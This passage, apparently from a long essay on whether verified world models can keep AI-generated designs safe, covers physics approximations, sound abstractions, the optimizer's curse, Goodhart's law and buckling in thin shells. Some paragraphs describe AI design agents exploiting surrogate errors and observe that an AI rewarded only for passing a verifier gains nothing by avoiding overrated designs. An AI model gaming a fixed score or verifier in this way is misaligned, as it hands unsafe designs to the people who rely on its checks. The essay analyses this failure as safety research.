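That reply fits gas flow well, since the Knudsen number indicates how much the Navier–Stokes equations leave out, but it fits creep in steel poorly. Metallurgists discovered the weakness of Grade 91 steel through longer tests, not through quantum mechanics.

### Calculating when water freezes

The two commenters tested their positions on the freezing of water. The defender deliberately claimed only that an imaginary computer of unlimited power, given the Standard Model with no approximations and no adjustable numbers, would calculate the right freezing point. On a real computer, people have to simplify the calculation in stages.

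1. They drop the weak nuclear force, which causes certain radioactive decays and has no bearing on ice. They also drop the gravity between molecules. Two neighbouring water molecules attract each other gravitationally with an energy of about 10⁻³³ eV, whereas the hydrogen bond between them has about 0.2.
2. They replace quarks with whole protons and neutrons. Supercomputers can calculate the proton's mass quite well from the underlying theory, but when the commenters wrote, such calculations could handle about two protons or neutrons together, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. Physicists therefore use a simpler description of the nucleus.
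3. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which quantum electrodynamics describes. Two very different ways of measuring its central constant agree to about one part in 10⁸. Its predictions for atoms with two electrons match experiments to within a few parts per million.
4. Water has far too many electrons for an exact solution, so researchers approximate them, most often with density functional theory. This method works with the density of the electrons instead of tracking them all jointly. The researchers then let the nuclei move under the resulting forces and see whether ice grows or melts.

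In the first three stages, people discard effects they know to be tiny, or replace them with something they have tested thoroughly. The fourth stage, by contrast, uses density functional theory, which would be exact if anyone knew one of its ingredients exactly. Nobody does, so researchers choose among many approximate versions, and an outsider could suspect them of choosing whichever gives the answer they already know.

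The defender answered this suspicion with an example from semiconductors. For decades, density functional theory gave values that were too small for the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. Researchers in the field knew this and did not accept special corrections that would have hidden the error. This is good evidence that they weren't quietly adjusting their results, but weaker evidence that calculation alone can expose an error, because they learned of this one by measuring real semiconductors.

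Predictions of ice's melting point have a similar history. The most widely used versions of the theory put it more than 100 degrees too high, and a more recent one reduces the error to about 40. A better approximation came closer to the truth, as the defender would expect. But researchers could calculate these errors because people have known for centuries at what temperature ice melts. They would have no measured melting point for a material that exists only in an AI's proposal.

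The sceptic also argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict forms such as Ice VII, which appears under great pressure. That is probably true of a person working unaided, but computer simulations predicted superionic ice, in which hydrogen ions flow through a fixed lattice of oxygen, about two decades before laser experiments produced convincing evidence of it. Theory can therefore sometimes predict behaviour in a new regime before it is observed, even when its value for the melting point of ordinary ice is off by tens of degrees.

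### What a sound abstraction is

A safety proof needs more than a record of good predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 4 models have been formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws. A coarse model is a sound abstraction of a finer one if it allows every behaviour that the finer one allows.

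In symbols, let f be one step of the fine model, g one step of the coarse model, and a the relation that matches each fine state with its coarse descriptions. Writing a semicolon for "and then", the condition is

f ; a ⪯ a ; g.

The condition requires that, after a fine step, the coarse description of the new state is one that a coarse step can reach from the coarse description of the starting state.

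As an invented example, take a part that is x degrees warmer than its surroundings. Each minute it loses a tenth of that excess and gains up to 3 degrees from a heater, so its next excess is 0.9x + h, with h anywhere from 0 to 3. The specification forbids an excess above 30. A coarse model could sort the temperatures into bands:

| Band | Excess now | Excess a minute later | Bands the coarse model must allow next |
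|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0 to 10 | 0 to 12 | Cool, Warm |
| Warm | 10 to 20 | 9 to 21 | Cool, Warm, Hot |
| Hot | 20 to 30 | 18 to 30 | Warm, Hot |

No band leads to a temperature above 30 degrees. By checking three rows, a verifier has proved that a part starting at or below 30 degrees never exceeds 30 degrees, whatever the heater does within its range.

The coarse model also allows behaviours that cannot happen, such as the part going from Cool to Warm to Hot in two minutes, when the real part would need at least seven. These extra behaviours can make a proof fail for a safe design, but they can't make an unsafe design pass. Leaving out a real behaviour is more dangerous because it can let an unsafe design pass. For example, an engineer who had only watched the heater on a low setting might leave out the step from Warm to Hot, and the verifier would then accept a proof that the part never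 gets hot. Fourier's law with the handbook conductivity fails in this way for the 10-nanometre fin, because it leaves out most of the warming.

Soundness guarantees nothing if the fine model is wrong, for example if the heater can really add 4 degrees a minute. Carroll's argument is valuable to Dalrymple and colleagues because there is little reason to fear such an error if the fine model is the Core Theory.

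Fundamental physics is hard to apply directly because it describes matter at a much lower level than engineers work at. In the example, one number describes the part and one line of arithmetic gives its next state. Thirty molecules of water contain 300 electrons. Even if each electron had only two possible states, a complete quantum description would take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations avoid this calculation, but a sound abstraction needs a proven bound on what they leave out, for every state the part might enter. Dalrymple and colleagues call the approach very ambitious and name its immense computational complexity as one of the main challenges. They suggest working in layers, with fluids built from molecules and molecules from atoms. That would divide the work, but the model of each layer would have to allow for everything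 that might happen in the layer below, and these allowances could add up until safe designs fail the safety check.

Omohundro pointed out in the comments that people can often prove things without simulating them. A weight on a spring obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx, where m is now its mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed, never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. The three-row table is a proof of the same kind. Both work because someone found a simple quantity that is enough to prove the result. Nobody can work out from conservation of energy alone when ice melts, or which grain boundary in a steel pipe will soften first. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a person with a doctorate by 2026. They can now do so, which makes the labour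 of finding proofs a weaker objection than it was in 2024. But someone still has to find a bound that is true and tight enough to be useful, and nobody seems to have one for long-term creep in steel.

### Facts that physics does not supply

Even unlimited computing power would leave some safety questions open, because physical laws determine how a system changes from one moment to the next, but someone has to supply its starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about toxicity. Whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. For example, the malaria drug primaquine is safe for most people but can destroy the red blood cells of those who inherit a shortage of a particular enzyme. The same physical laws apply to both groups, so we need biological data to learn that the second group exists.

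Dalrymple and colleagues propose to infer such facts from observations, while allowing cautiously for what remains unknown. That is reasonable, but it brings back the problem that fundamental physics was supposed to remove. The toxicity model would rest on measurements of certain cells and people, so it would have a tested range like any other fitted relation.

The same gap exists in engineering. A drawing gives a steel part's shape and grade, but not its impurities, grain structure or weld flaws. Even a perfect quantum calculation for the *Schenectady* would have needed data on what was actually in the plates.

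### Truth, computation and data

The evidence strongly favours Carroll and Omohundro's view that the Core Theory is true of ordinary objects. But Carroll says it would be ludicrous to claim that people therefore understand the higher levels. Omohundro's defender in the thread, who argued at length for the physics, also said he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can apply the basic laws at the scale of a real product, and whether people know enough about its materials and surroundings to begin.

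The answer varies with the design. Calculations from first principles have matched experiment for thin membranes of pure silicon, so researchers can rely heavily on theory to predict how such parts behave outside the tested range. For a welded steel pipe or a new drug, they lack both the calculation and some of the data. Premise 1 therefore still holds for working models, with one correction. The error outside the tested range is unknown mostly because nobody has calculated or measured it, and very rarely, if ever, because the basic laws are wrong there.

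## Why optimization pushes designs towards a model's limits

The limits of working models would matter less if designers rarely came near them. According to Premise 2 of the argument, optimizers tend to favour designs outside the tested ranges. Whether they do depends on how performance varies with the design, where the model's errors are largest, and how many variables the optimizer can change at once.

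### Performance that improves all the way to the limit

Suppose an engineer cools a chip by holding a cold plate close to it, with air in the gap. By Fourier's law, each square metre of the gap carries

h = k/L

watts per degree of temperature difference, where L is the width of the gap and k is the conductivity of air, about 0.026 W/m·K. An optimizer searches for the width with the highest h. The slope of the curve, −k/L², is negative at every width and never reaches zero, so a narrower gap always scores higher. The optimizer will therefore return the narrowest gap that its instructions allow.

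Real air conducts less heat across a narrow gap than the formula predicts. The gas next to a wall does not quite reach the wall's temperature, for much the same reason that it slips along the wall. At sea level, this is roughly equivalent to widening the gap by 0.22 µm, if molecules leave each wall at the wall's temperature. The true h is then about k/(L + 0.22 µm), which stays below 118,000 however narrow the gap.

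| Narrowest gap allowed | Knudsen number | h by Fourier's law (W/m²·K) | h with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 µm | 0.01 | 3,800 | 3,700 |
| 1 µm | 0.07 | 26,000 | 21,000 |
| 100 nm | 0.7 | 260,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 nm | 6.8 | 2,600,000 | 113,000 |

In every row, the optimizer picks the limit. A limit of 6.8 µm could come from a specification that caps the Knudsen number at 0.01. The narrower limits could be the smallest gaps that various workshops can make, which don't depend on where Fourier's law holds. As manufacturing improves, an optimum set by such a limit moves further outside the domain of validity unless somebody writes the domain into the specification.

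The optimizer correctly chose the narrowest gap, which cools best. But it underestimates the temperature difference, which is the unsafe direction for an error. The predicted difference across the 100-nanometre gap is 5 degrees, and the actual difference is about 16.

With more variables, the optimum can lie on several limits at once. If the score is a weighted sum of the variables and each has its own upper and lower limit, the best design sits in a corner, with every variable at one limit or the other. Few real scores are that simple, but it takes only one steadily improving variable to put a design on an edge. (Optimizers can also trim a structure until several kinds of failure threaten at the same load, as *Thin shells and long bridges* describes.)

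### The optimizer's curse

Optimizers also tend to pick designs that the model overrates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes one line. Let s be a design's score and v its true merit. Let w be the design with the highest score and b the design that is truly best. Then

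s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because no design has more merit than b, and the second because no design scores higher than w. If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the winner is overrated, averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

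The size of the effect does depend on such assumptions. Suppose that true merit v and model error e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The score s = v + e then has a standard deviation of √2σ. The highest of N scores averages √2σ·m, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula

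m ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴,

which comes to 3.24 for a thousand designs and 4.87 for a million. Merit and error contribute equally to the score, so on average half of any score is error. The model therefore overrates the winner by

½ × √2σ × m = σm/√2,

or about 2.3σ for 1,000 designs and 3.4σ for 1,000,000. If engineers allow a safety margin of 2σ, the error in the average winner out of 1,000 uses up all of it.

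In these figures, searching a thousand times as many designs raises the overrating by only half. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that the average overrating is at most 2σ√(ln N) if the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The other half of the winner's score is real merit. The best-scoring of 1,000 designs is truly 2.3σ better than average, and the scores alone give no basis for a better choice. This form of the curse is therefore a reason to doubt the predicted margin, but not the choice of design.

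The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ widely in merit. Smith and Winkler gave an example with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error when the spacing is zero, 0.54 when it is one standard deviation, and 0.21 when it is two. The last two figures come from a correction published in 2007. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does.

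Shared errors also weaken the curse, since an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect the ranking. A model makes mostly the same errors on a million slight variations of one wing, so the top-scoring design is overrated much less than it would be among a million independent designs.

### Larger errors on unfamiliar designs

The optimizer's curse favours unfamiliar designs over familiar ones when the model's errors grow with distance from the data, but not when the errors are equally large everywhere.

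Suppose 900 of the 1,000 designs resemble ones that people have tested, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of σ. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2σ. True merit has the same distribution in both groups, with standard deviation σ. The scores of familiar designs then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1)σ = 1.41σ, and on average half of a score is error. For unfamiliar designs, the standard deviation is √(1 + 4)σ = 2.24σ, and on average four-fifths of a score is error.

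| Best-scoring design, on average | Score | True merit |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 900 familiar designs | 4.5σ | 2.3σ |
| Best of 100 unfamiliar designs | 5.6σ | 1.1σ |
| Best of 900,000 familiar designs | 6.9σ | 3.4σ |
| Best of 100,000 unfamiliar designs | 9.8σ | 2.0σ |

Although only a tenth of the designs are unfamiliar, the highest-scoring design is unfamiliar about 85% of the time in the search of 1,000 and almost always in the search of a million. On average, it has less true merit than the highest-scoring familiar design.

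Engineers report this pattern with surrogates, which are fast learned approximations of measurements or of a simulator (a program that solves a physical model's equations for a given design). Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, had optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings with the help of a surrogate. They say that its errors vary most away from the wings in its training data, which is where optimization pushes. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes an optimizer that prefers designs rare or absent in the data because the errors there are favourable. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call a related failure in the design of on-chip inductors the optimization illusion. The surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation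 shows that it misses by a wide margin. (*What happened when computer-generated designs were checked* covers the measurements.)

A model built from equations usually makes more systematic errors than a surrogate does. In the cooling example, Fourier's law overestimates the performance of every narrow gap, so the optimizer doesn't need to try many designs before it finds an overrated one.

### Rare but very large errors

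The calculations so far use normal distributions, in which extreme errors are extremely rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares that case with one in which extreme errors are more common. When merit and error are both normally distributed and merit varies more, merit keeps rising as the optimizer demands higher scores. In the second case, merit follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls slowly with its size. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a large error. For one choice of tail, designs scoring above m have an average merit of about 1/m², so those scoring above 10 average about 0.01.

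The fall is so steep partly because Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that large errors tend to go with low merit. If errors and merit are independent, expected merit stops short of its maximum instead of collapsing. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors have a heavier tail than merit, higher scores can go with lower merit among the top-scoring options.

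A physical model that is accurate in one regime and badly wrong in the next, as Fourier's law is for silicon, could have heavy-tailed errors. Good average accuracy does little to protect a search from such errors. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can be arbitrarily close to a perfect fit, by the usual statistical measure, and still rank the worst candidate first. If a surrogate badly overrates one design in 10,000, and those designs outscore all the others, a search of 1,000 designs picks one of them about 10% of the time, and a search of a million almost always does.

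### Many variables at once

Yang and colleagues describe each wing by 38 variables. If a design is chosen at random from the allowed ranges, each variable has a 0.9 probability of falling in the central 90% of its range. The probability that all 38 do is 0.9³⁸, or about 0.018, so about 98% of the possible designs have at least one value near the edge of its range. With 10 variables, the figure is 65%. With 153, the number that one standard test wing has, only about one design in ten million has no values near an edge.

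This arithmetic alone does not show that the designs are untested. If engineers had drawn their test designs at random from the same ranges, 98% would also have had an unusual value, and the data would cover the edges as well as the middle. Real data are usually more concentrated near the middle. Yang and colleagues measure each variable in standard deviations from the average wing in the dataset, and allow it to run from −3.5 to 3.5. These limits include 93% of the wings in the dataset. When all 38 variables are combined, the typical distance from the average wing is √38, or 6.2, for wings in the dataset and about 12.5 for designs drawn at random from the allowed ranges. A design with every variable at its limit is 21.6 away.

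An engineer could also check every variable against its tested range and still approve a wing unlike any that anyone has tested, because the variables may be combined in a new way. If each variable can only be high or low, 38 of them give about 275 billion combinations, and the dataset has 4,239 wings.

People do not need to test every combination when they know which ones matter. For gas flow, the Knudsen and Mach numbers summarize a long list of lengths, speeds, temperatures and pressures. The volume argument is therefore strongest for surrogates that learned entirely from examples, and weakest for models in which a few such ratios determine the regime. A large untested volume also only gives the optimizer more unfamiliar designs to choose from, some of which will score well because of performance trends or errors.

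### Extremal Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as in the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to extreme cases, where a relationship learned from ordinary cases no longer holds.

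An extremal failure can happen because the model was always too simple. In an invented example, a design has one variable x and a true merit of x − 0.05x³. Engineers test it for x between 0 and 1. The cubic term subtracts at most 0.05 in that range, which measurement scatter could easily hide, so they fit the straight line s = x. An optimizer allowed to go up to x = 5 will choose x = 5, where the line predicts a merit of 5 but the true merit is −1.25.

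Keeping x inside the tested range would have given a design with a predicted merit of 1 and a true merit of 0.95. But the design with the highest true merit, 1.72, is outside that range, at x = 2.58. Staying inside therefore makes the prediction reliable but gives up almost half the available merit, so designers have a reason to go outside.

An extremal failure can also come from a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that wind speed depends on height differently within the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it, so a relation that is correct in that layer fails higher up. The narrow air gap is another example.

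*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and treats regressional Goodhart as easier to correct. Smith and Winkler correct for the optimizer's curse by replacing each score with the merit one should expect given that score. In the example with two groups of designs, this means dividing familiar scores by two and unfamiliar ones by five, after which a familiar design usually wins. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. They are hard to obtain outside the tested range, where by premise 1 nobody knows how large the errors are. Someone who wrongly assumed that the errors were equally large everywhere would divide all the scores by two and still choose the unfamiliar design.

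### When the optimizer stays inside

In some problems the best design lies well within the tested range. An aircraft in level flight has a drag of roughly Av² + B/v² at speed v, where the first term comes mostly from friction and the second from producing lift. Drag is lowest at v = (B/A)^¼, where the two terms balance. An optimizer that minimizes drag will stop at that speed, which engineers have usually tested. Mature products probably have many such balances, because earlier designers looked for them. But an optimizer can find a balance only if the model includes both of the effects that create it. In the example with the cubic term, the true optimum was also a balance, but the straight line left out the cubic term that created it.

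Errors can also steer an optimizer away from designs outside the model's domain, if the model underrates them. The conventional gas equations underestimate flow through the narrowest ducts, which is harmless because an optimizer looking for high flow would tend to avoid those ducts. The same missing physics is dangerous in gas bearings, because the equations overestimate the load that the thinnest bearings can carry, and an optimizer looking for high load would favor them.

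A model can be useful even if it overrates some designs. Ma and Zhao show that if it overrates at most a fraction p of designs by more than some tolerance, the chance that it overrates the winner of a search among N designs by more than that tolerance is at most Np. When p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is at most 1% in a search of 1,000 designs, but the bound guarantees nothing in a search of 100,000 or more.

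Their experiments show that a wide search can even reduce the failures. They trained surrogates to choose settings for machine-learning programs and structures for neural networks, where they knew every candidate's true value. Some surrogates that predict from similar known cases overrated up to a third of random candidates, but as the search widened, they overrated the winner less often, and eventually never. Surrogates that fit a straight-line relation were less predictable. Two built the same way each overrated about a quarter of random candidates, but in searches of 1,000 candidates, one never overrated the winner and the other always did. These are not physical designs, but the results count against any general rule that more search means more error.

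Designers can also change what the optimizer maximizes, for example by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how most research on optimizing from fixed datasets discourages surrogates from overestimating designs far from the data. (*Choosing designs for which the models hold* compares such methods.) Designers can also reward reliability directly, as in WingBench, where some optimizers rank a wing by its predicted performance multiplied by the estimated chance that a detailed simulation will return a valid result.

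The same optimizers add a bonus for uncertainty, which favours designs whose predicted performance is less certain. This is useful when new tests can be run during the search, because testing an unfamiliar design provides more information, but it is a poor way to choose a design that nobody will test.

### What a more capable AI changes

A more capable AI can search more designs. In the simplest case, going from a thousand designs to a million raises the overrating only from 2.3σ to 3.4σ. The effect is larger when unfamiliar designs have larger errors, as in the example with two groups, where the same increase raises the average error in the score of the top-scoring unfamiliar design from 4.5σ to 7.9σ. A more capable AI may also vary more features of a product at once, so that fewer of its designs resemble earlier ones.

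But an AI agent may also be better at judging where the model fails. In one WingBench run, the surrogate predicted lift-to-drag ratios of 32.76 and 35.70 for an agent's first two wings, and the detailed simulation returned 32.06 and 33.15. Without being told to, the agent then subtracted a penalty that grew with each wing's distance from the nearest wing in the data, and its next design reached 33.40. Yang and colleagues consider a correction based on two results weak evidence, and the wing after that was no better.

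In another run, an agent built a second predictor that was about 12% too optimistic, while the original surrogate was accurate to within 0.5%. The agent noticed the error and stopped relying on the second predictor. All the agents used the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would judge better.

An AI's judgement about where a model fails keeps a design inside the model's validity domain only if the AI has a reason to use that judgement. An AI rewarded for the built product's measured performance benefits from avoiding designs whose performance the model overestimates. An AI rewarded for the score under a fixed world model, or for passing the verifier, gains nothing by avoiding them.

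## Thin shells and long bridges: the record in structural engineering

Structural engineers were optimizing designs long before they had computers. They made aircraft lighter and bridges cheaper, and checked the results with formulas that had worked until then. Their record tests two premises of the argument, with people as the optimizers. Premise 2 is that optimizers favour designs outside the tested range, and premise 3 is that the model's errors there are often large enough to make an unsafe design look safe.

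### Why thin cylinders buckle early

An empty drinks can will support a person who stands on it carefully, but it collapses if someone taps its side. Engineers call this sudden change of shape buckling. Classical theory gives the stress at which a perfect metal cylinder, squeezed along its length, should buckle:

σ = 0.605 E t/r,

where E is the stiffness of the metal, t the thickness of the wall and r the radius. Multiplying by the area of the wall, 2πrt, gives the load:

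P = 3.8 E t².

The radius cancels out. For a cylinder of a given radius, halving the wall thickness halves the weight and should reduce the strength to a quarter.

Aircraft makers began to use thin load-bearing shells in the late 1920s, and tests soon contradicted buckling theory. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that some cylinders buckled at 10% of the calculated load. Nominally identical cylinders tested by the same researcher buckled at widely different loads.

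Bushnell (1981) explains in *Buckling of Shells* that a thin wall is usually several orders of magnitude stiffer against squeezing than against bending. A compressed shell therefore stores a lot of energy with hardly any visible change of shape, and it can release that energy by folding into dimples. Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that a cylinder can also rest in various dimpled shapes at loads well below the classical buckling load. A small dent is enough to push the shell into one of these shapes before the load reaches the classical value. By 1950 other researchers had proved that shells are extremely sensitive to dents, and had calculated how the peak load drops as the dents get deeper.

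Many structures tolerate small flaws. A flat plate does because it can carry increasing load after it buckles. A thin cylinder's capacity drops sharply once it buckles, and the perfect shape is close to a best case. The classical formula therefore overestimates the strength of nearly every real cylinder, as premise 3 requires.

Dent depth alone is a poor guide to which cylinders a manufacturer should reject, as Yang and Schneider (2026) show in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*. They simulated a cylinder with a single smooth dent, one wall thickness deep, and pressed its ends together by half the distance at which classical theory says a perfect cylinder buckles. The cylinder buckled when the dent's width was between 0.82 and 0.99 times the natural size of a buckle, but not when the dent was narrower or wider. At one fixed width and a slightly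 greater shortening, dents about one wall thickness deep caused buckling, while shallower and deeper ones did not.

Such a shell can buckle in several ways, and changing the dent can change which happens first. Yang and Schneider conclude that there is no obvious single number for ranking dents by how much they weaken the shell, even when depth and width describe the dents completely. Real shells have many irregular dents. A safety specification could still set a load limit low enough to cover the worst dent it allows, but someone would first have to work out which dent that is.

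*The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024) describes tests on spherical shells whose measured strength rose from about 5% to 86% of the theoretical value as the experimenters eliminated severe defects. It also reports that the defect with the largest amplitude determines when a pressurized hemisphere buckles, so depth seems to predict buckling better there than it did in the simulated cylinder.

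### Knockdown factors

Aircraft designers needed usable numbers before anybody could explain the test results. They multiplied the classical load by a knockdown factor, γ, chosen so that most of the measured strengths lay above the corrected value. For plain cylinders under compression, NASA recommends

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(r/t)/16.

The table applies this formula to aluminium cylinders of one metre radius, assuming that the metal doesn't yield before the wall buckles.

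| Wall thickness | r/t | γ | Load by the classical formula | Load with the knockdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 100 | 0.58 | 2,710 tonnes | 1,580 tonnes |
| 2 mm | 500 | 0.32 | 108 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| 1 mm | 1,000 | 0.22 | 27 tonnes | 6 tonnes |

Suppose the cylinder has to carry 27 tonnes. The classical formula gives a wall thickness of 1 mm, but with the factor applied, a 1 mm wall is rated for only 6 tonnes, and the designer needs about 1.8 mm. Thinning the wall to save weight moves the design further down the table, toward the cases where the classical formula overpredicts most, much as narrowing the air gap did with Fourier's law.

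The knockdown factor is itself fitted to data that cover a limited range, mostly from about 200 compression tests made between 1928 and 1960. NASA restricts the formula to r/t below 1,500 and advises caution for cylinders longer than five times their radius, where it has not been tested experimentally. There is less evidence for other kinds of wall. For unstiffened cylinders whose walls are stiffer in one direction than another, the recommendation is based on three two-layer cylinders of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine of wound glass fibre. NASA says that designers of modern structures had to extrapolate from the original guidelines as they saw fit.

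### Designs with several ways to fail at once

Saving material can also make a structure sensitive to flaws it would otherwise tolerate. When a flat metal panel with ribs along it, like those used in aircraft wings, is compressed, the whole panel can bow like a column, or the thin sheet between the ribs can ripple. If rippling starts at 100 tonnes and bowing at 150, the extra resistance to bowing looks like waste. A designer can move metal from the ribs to the sheet until both start at, say, 120 tonnes. The panel weighs the same and appears 20% stronger.

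The British engineer J. M. T. Thompson warned in the 1970s that small flaws can severely weaken such designs. A slight bow puts extra compression on one face of the panel. That face ripples early and loses stiffness, so the panel bows further. Each kind of buckling may be gradual and harmless on its own, but together they can cause a sudden collapse. An optimizer that uses only the two separate buckling loads can't account for this, because neither formula includes the interaction.

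In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues used an optimization program based on linear buckling theory to design aluminium panels in three shapes, then compressed five of them until they collapsed. The final failure of every panel showed significant interaction between different kinds of buckling. Five panels are a small sample, but the interaction evidently occurs in physical structures as well as in theory.

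The loss of strength is easiest to calculate for a column. In *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) model a column as a rigid bar of length L with a square cross-section of width b. The bar stands on a hinge with a spring that represents the column's resistance to bending. They minimize the column's cost, defined as its volume multiplied by the yield strength of its steel, the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently. The column can fail by buckling sideways or by yielding under direct compression. According to simple formulas, both failure loads equal the design load, P_d, in the cheapest design.

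Now let the column start with a slight tilt θ₀. When it leans at an angle θ, it can support a load P given by

P/P_d = tanh[α(θ − θ₀)] / (α sin θ), with α = 4L/b.

The tanh function rises steadily at first and then levels off, which represents the steel yielding. If the column is perfectly upright, P/P_d approaches 1 as θ approaches zero, so the column carries its full design load. If the column has an initial tilt θ₀, P/P_d starts from zero at θ = θ₀, rises to a peak below 1 and then falls. The peak is the most the column can carry.

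A tilt of one milliradian puts the top of the column out of line by one millimetre for every metre of height. The formula gives these peaks:

| Length ÷ width | Cheapest column, perfectly upright | Cheapest column, tilted by 1 milliradian | Column of the same width in steel twice as strong, with the same tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% of design load | 86% | 91% |
| 20 | 100% of design load | 80% | 86% |

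The slender column loses more, about a fifth of its strength, and leans by less than half a degree at peak load. Building the stockier column with a tenth of the tilt reduces its loss only about fourfold, from 13.6% to 3.2%.

The last column of the table shows a case where the two failure loads are further apart. Stronger steel doesn't change the buckling load of the upright column, so by the simple formulas it isn't worth paying for. But it halves α, because the spring now gives way later, and the tilted column recovers roughly a third of the strength it had lost. These figures ignore the share of the steel's strength that direct compression uses up. Kouhia and colleagues find that including it lowers the load further, by a significant amount.

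A loss of 20% is small compared with the losses in thin shells, and an ordinary safety factor would cover it. (*Choosing designs for which the models hold* discusses such margins.) Domes built from a lattice of bars can lose much more of their strength. One in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40% of the load calculated for a perfect dome.

### Optimizing with the flaws included

Engineers now understand and can calculate most of these effects. Modern programs can follow a shell as it deforms, and NASA reports that their predictions generally come within 5% of the measured buckling load if the analyst enters the shell's actual dents, edge conditions and uneven loading. Bushnell describes a detailed calculation for a conical water tank, which came within 6% of the load at which a laboratory model buckled. A Belgian water tower with this kind of tank had collapsed in 1972 while being filled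 for the first time.

The old knockdown factors are also too conservative for many modern shells. Researchers in the 1930s didn't yet know how much small dents mattered and often took little care to avoid them in their test shells. Shells in high-precision tests commonly reach 70% to 90% of the classical load, whereas the formula allows 22% at r/t = 1,000. For the casings of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, engineers replaced the traditional factor with a detailed analysis that included the measured shape, and compared it with a full-scale buckling test. They saved weight and could let the shuttle stand on the launch pad in stronger winds than the old factor would have allowed, while still showing an adequate margin.

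The 5% figure depends on knowing the dents, which nobody can measure until the cylinder is built. Designers can partly predict them from measurements of earlier cylinders, because each manufacturing process leaves a characteristic pattern. A large cylinder made from eight curved panels, for example, tends to be slightly oval, with eight waves around its circumference. The earlier measurements are useful even if the new cylinder has new dimensions, but much less so if it also needs a new manufacturing process.

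An optimizer can also account for flaws if its instructions include them. One group of engineers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best designs found so far, to reshape the cross-section of a cylinder. They scored each candidate both in its perfect form and with a flaw shaped like its own buckling pattern. This produced a cylinder with a wavy wall. The engineers built some of these cylinders in composite material, measured their flaws and loaded them until they buckled. The tests confirmed that imperfections had little effect on their strength. The wavy cylinders were also more efficient for their weight than even a perfect circular one.

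Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, use a more general method. They note that optimizing for stiffness or low stress often produces slender members that reach their buckling loads together, and that requiring a minimum buckling load doesn't control what happens afterwards. So they approximate the load that a structure can carry just after it starts to buckle as

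P = P₁(1 + c₁x + c₂x²),

where P₁ is the buckling load and x measures how far the structure has moved in its buckling pattern. If c₁ is not zero, the load falls when the structure buckles in one of the two directions. If c₁ is zero and c₂ is negative, it falls in both. Ferrari and Sigmund instruct the optimizer to keep c₁ small and c₂ above a positive minimum, which makes the resulting designs less sensitive to flaws. They tested this only in calculations, on flat trusses and frames.

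Sensitivity to flaws doesn't always make an optimized design worse, however. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, simulated a dome of 24 struts with a fixed total volume of material, and gave each copy random flaws. In the units of their calculation, the results were:

| Design of the dome | Average buckling load | Standard deviation |
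|---|---|---|
| All struts equally thick | 15,761 | 3,232 |
| Optimized for the average alone | 22,728 | 4,760 |
| Optimized for a high average and low scatter | 17,319 | 3,167 |

Optimizing for the average alone raised the scatter by 47%, but also raised the average by 44%. A copy of this design two standard deviations below the average would hold about 13,200, compared with 11,000 for the balanced design and 9,300 for the original. The balanced design is stronger only beyond about 3.4 standard deviations below the average. In a tall truss column that Liu and colleagues also optimized, the scatter was less than 1% of the average throughout. But even the optimization that ignored scatter averaged over flawed copies, so it used information that the designer of the cheapest column lacked.

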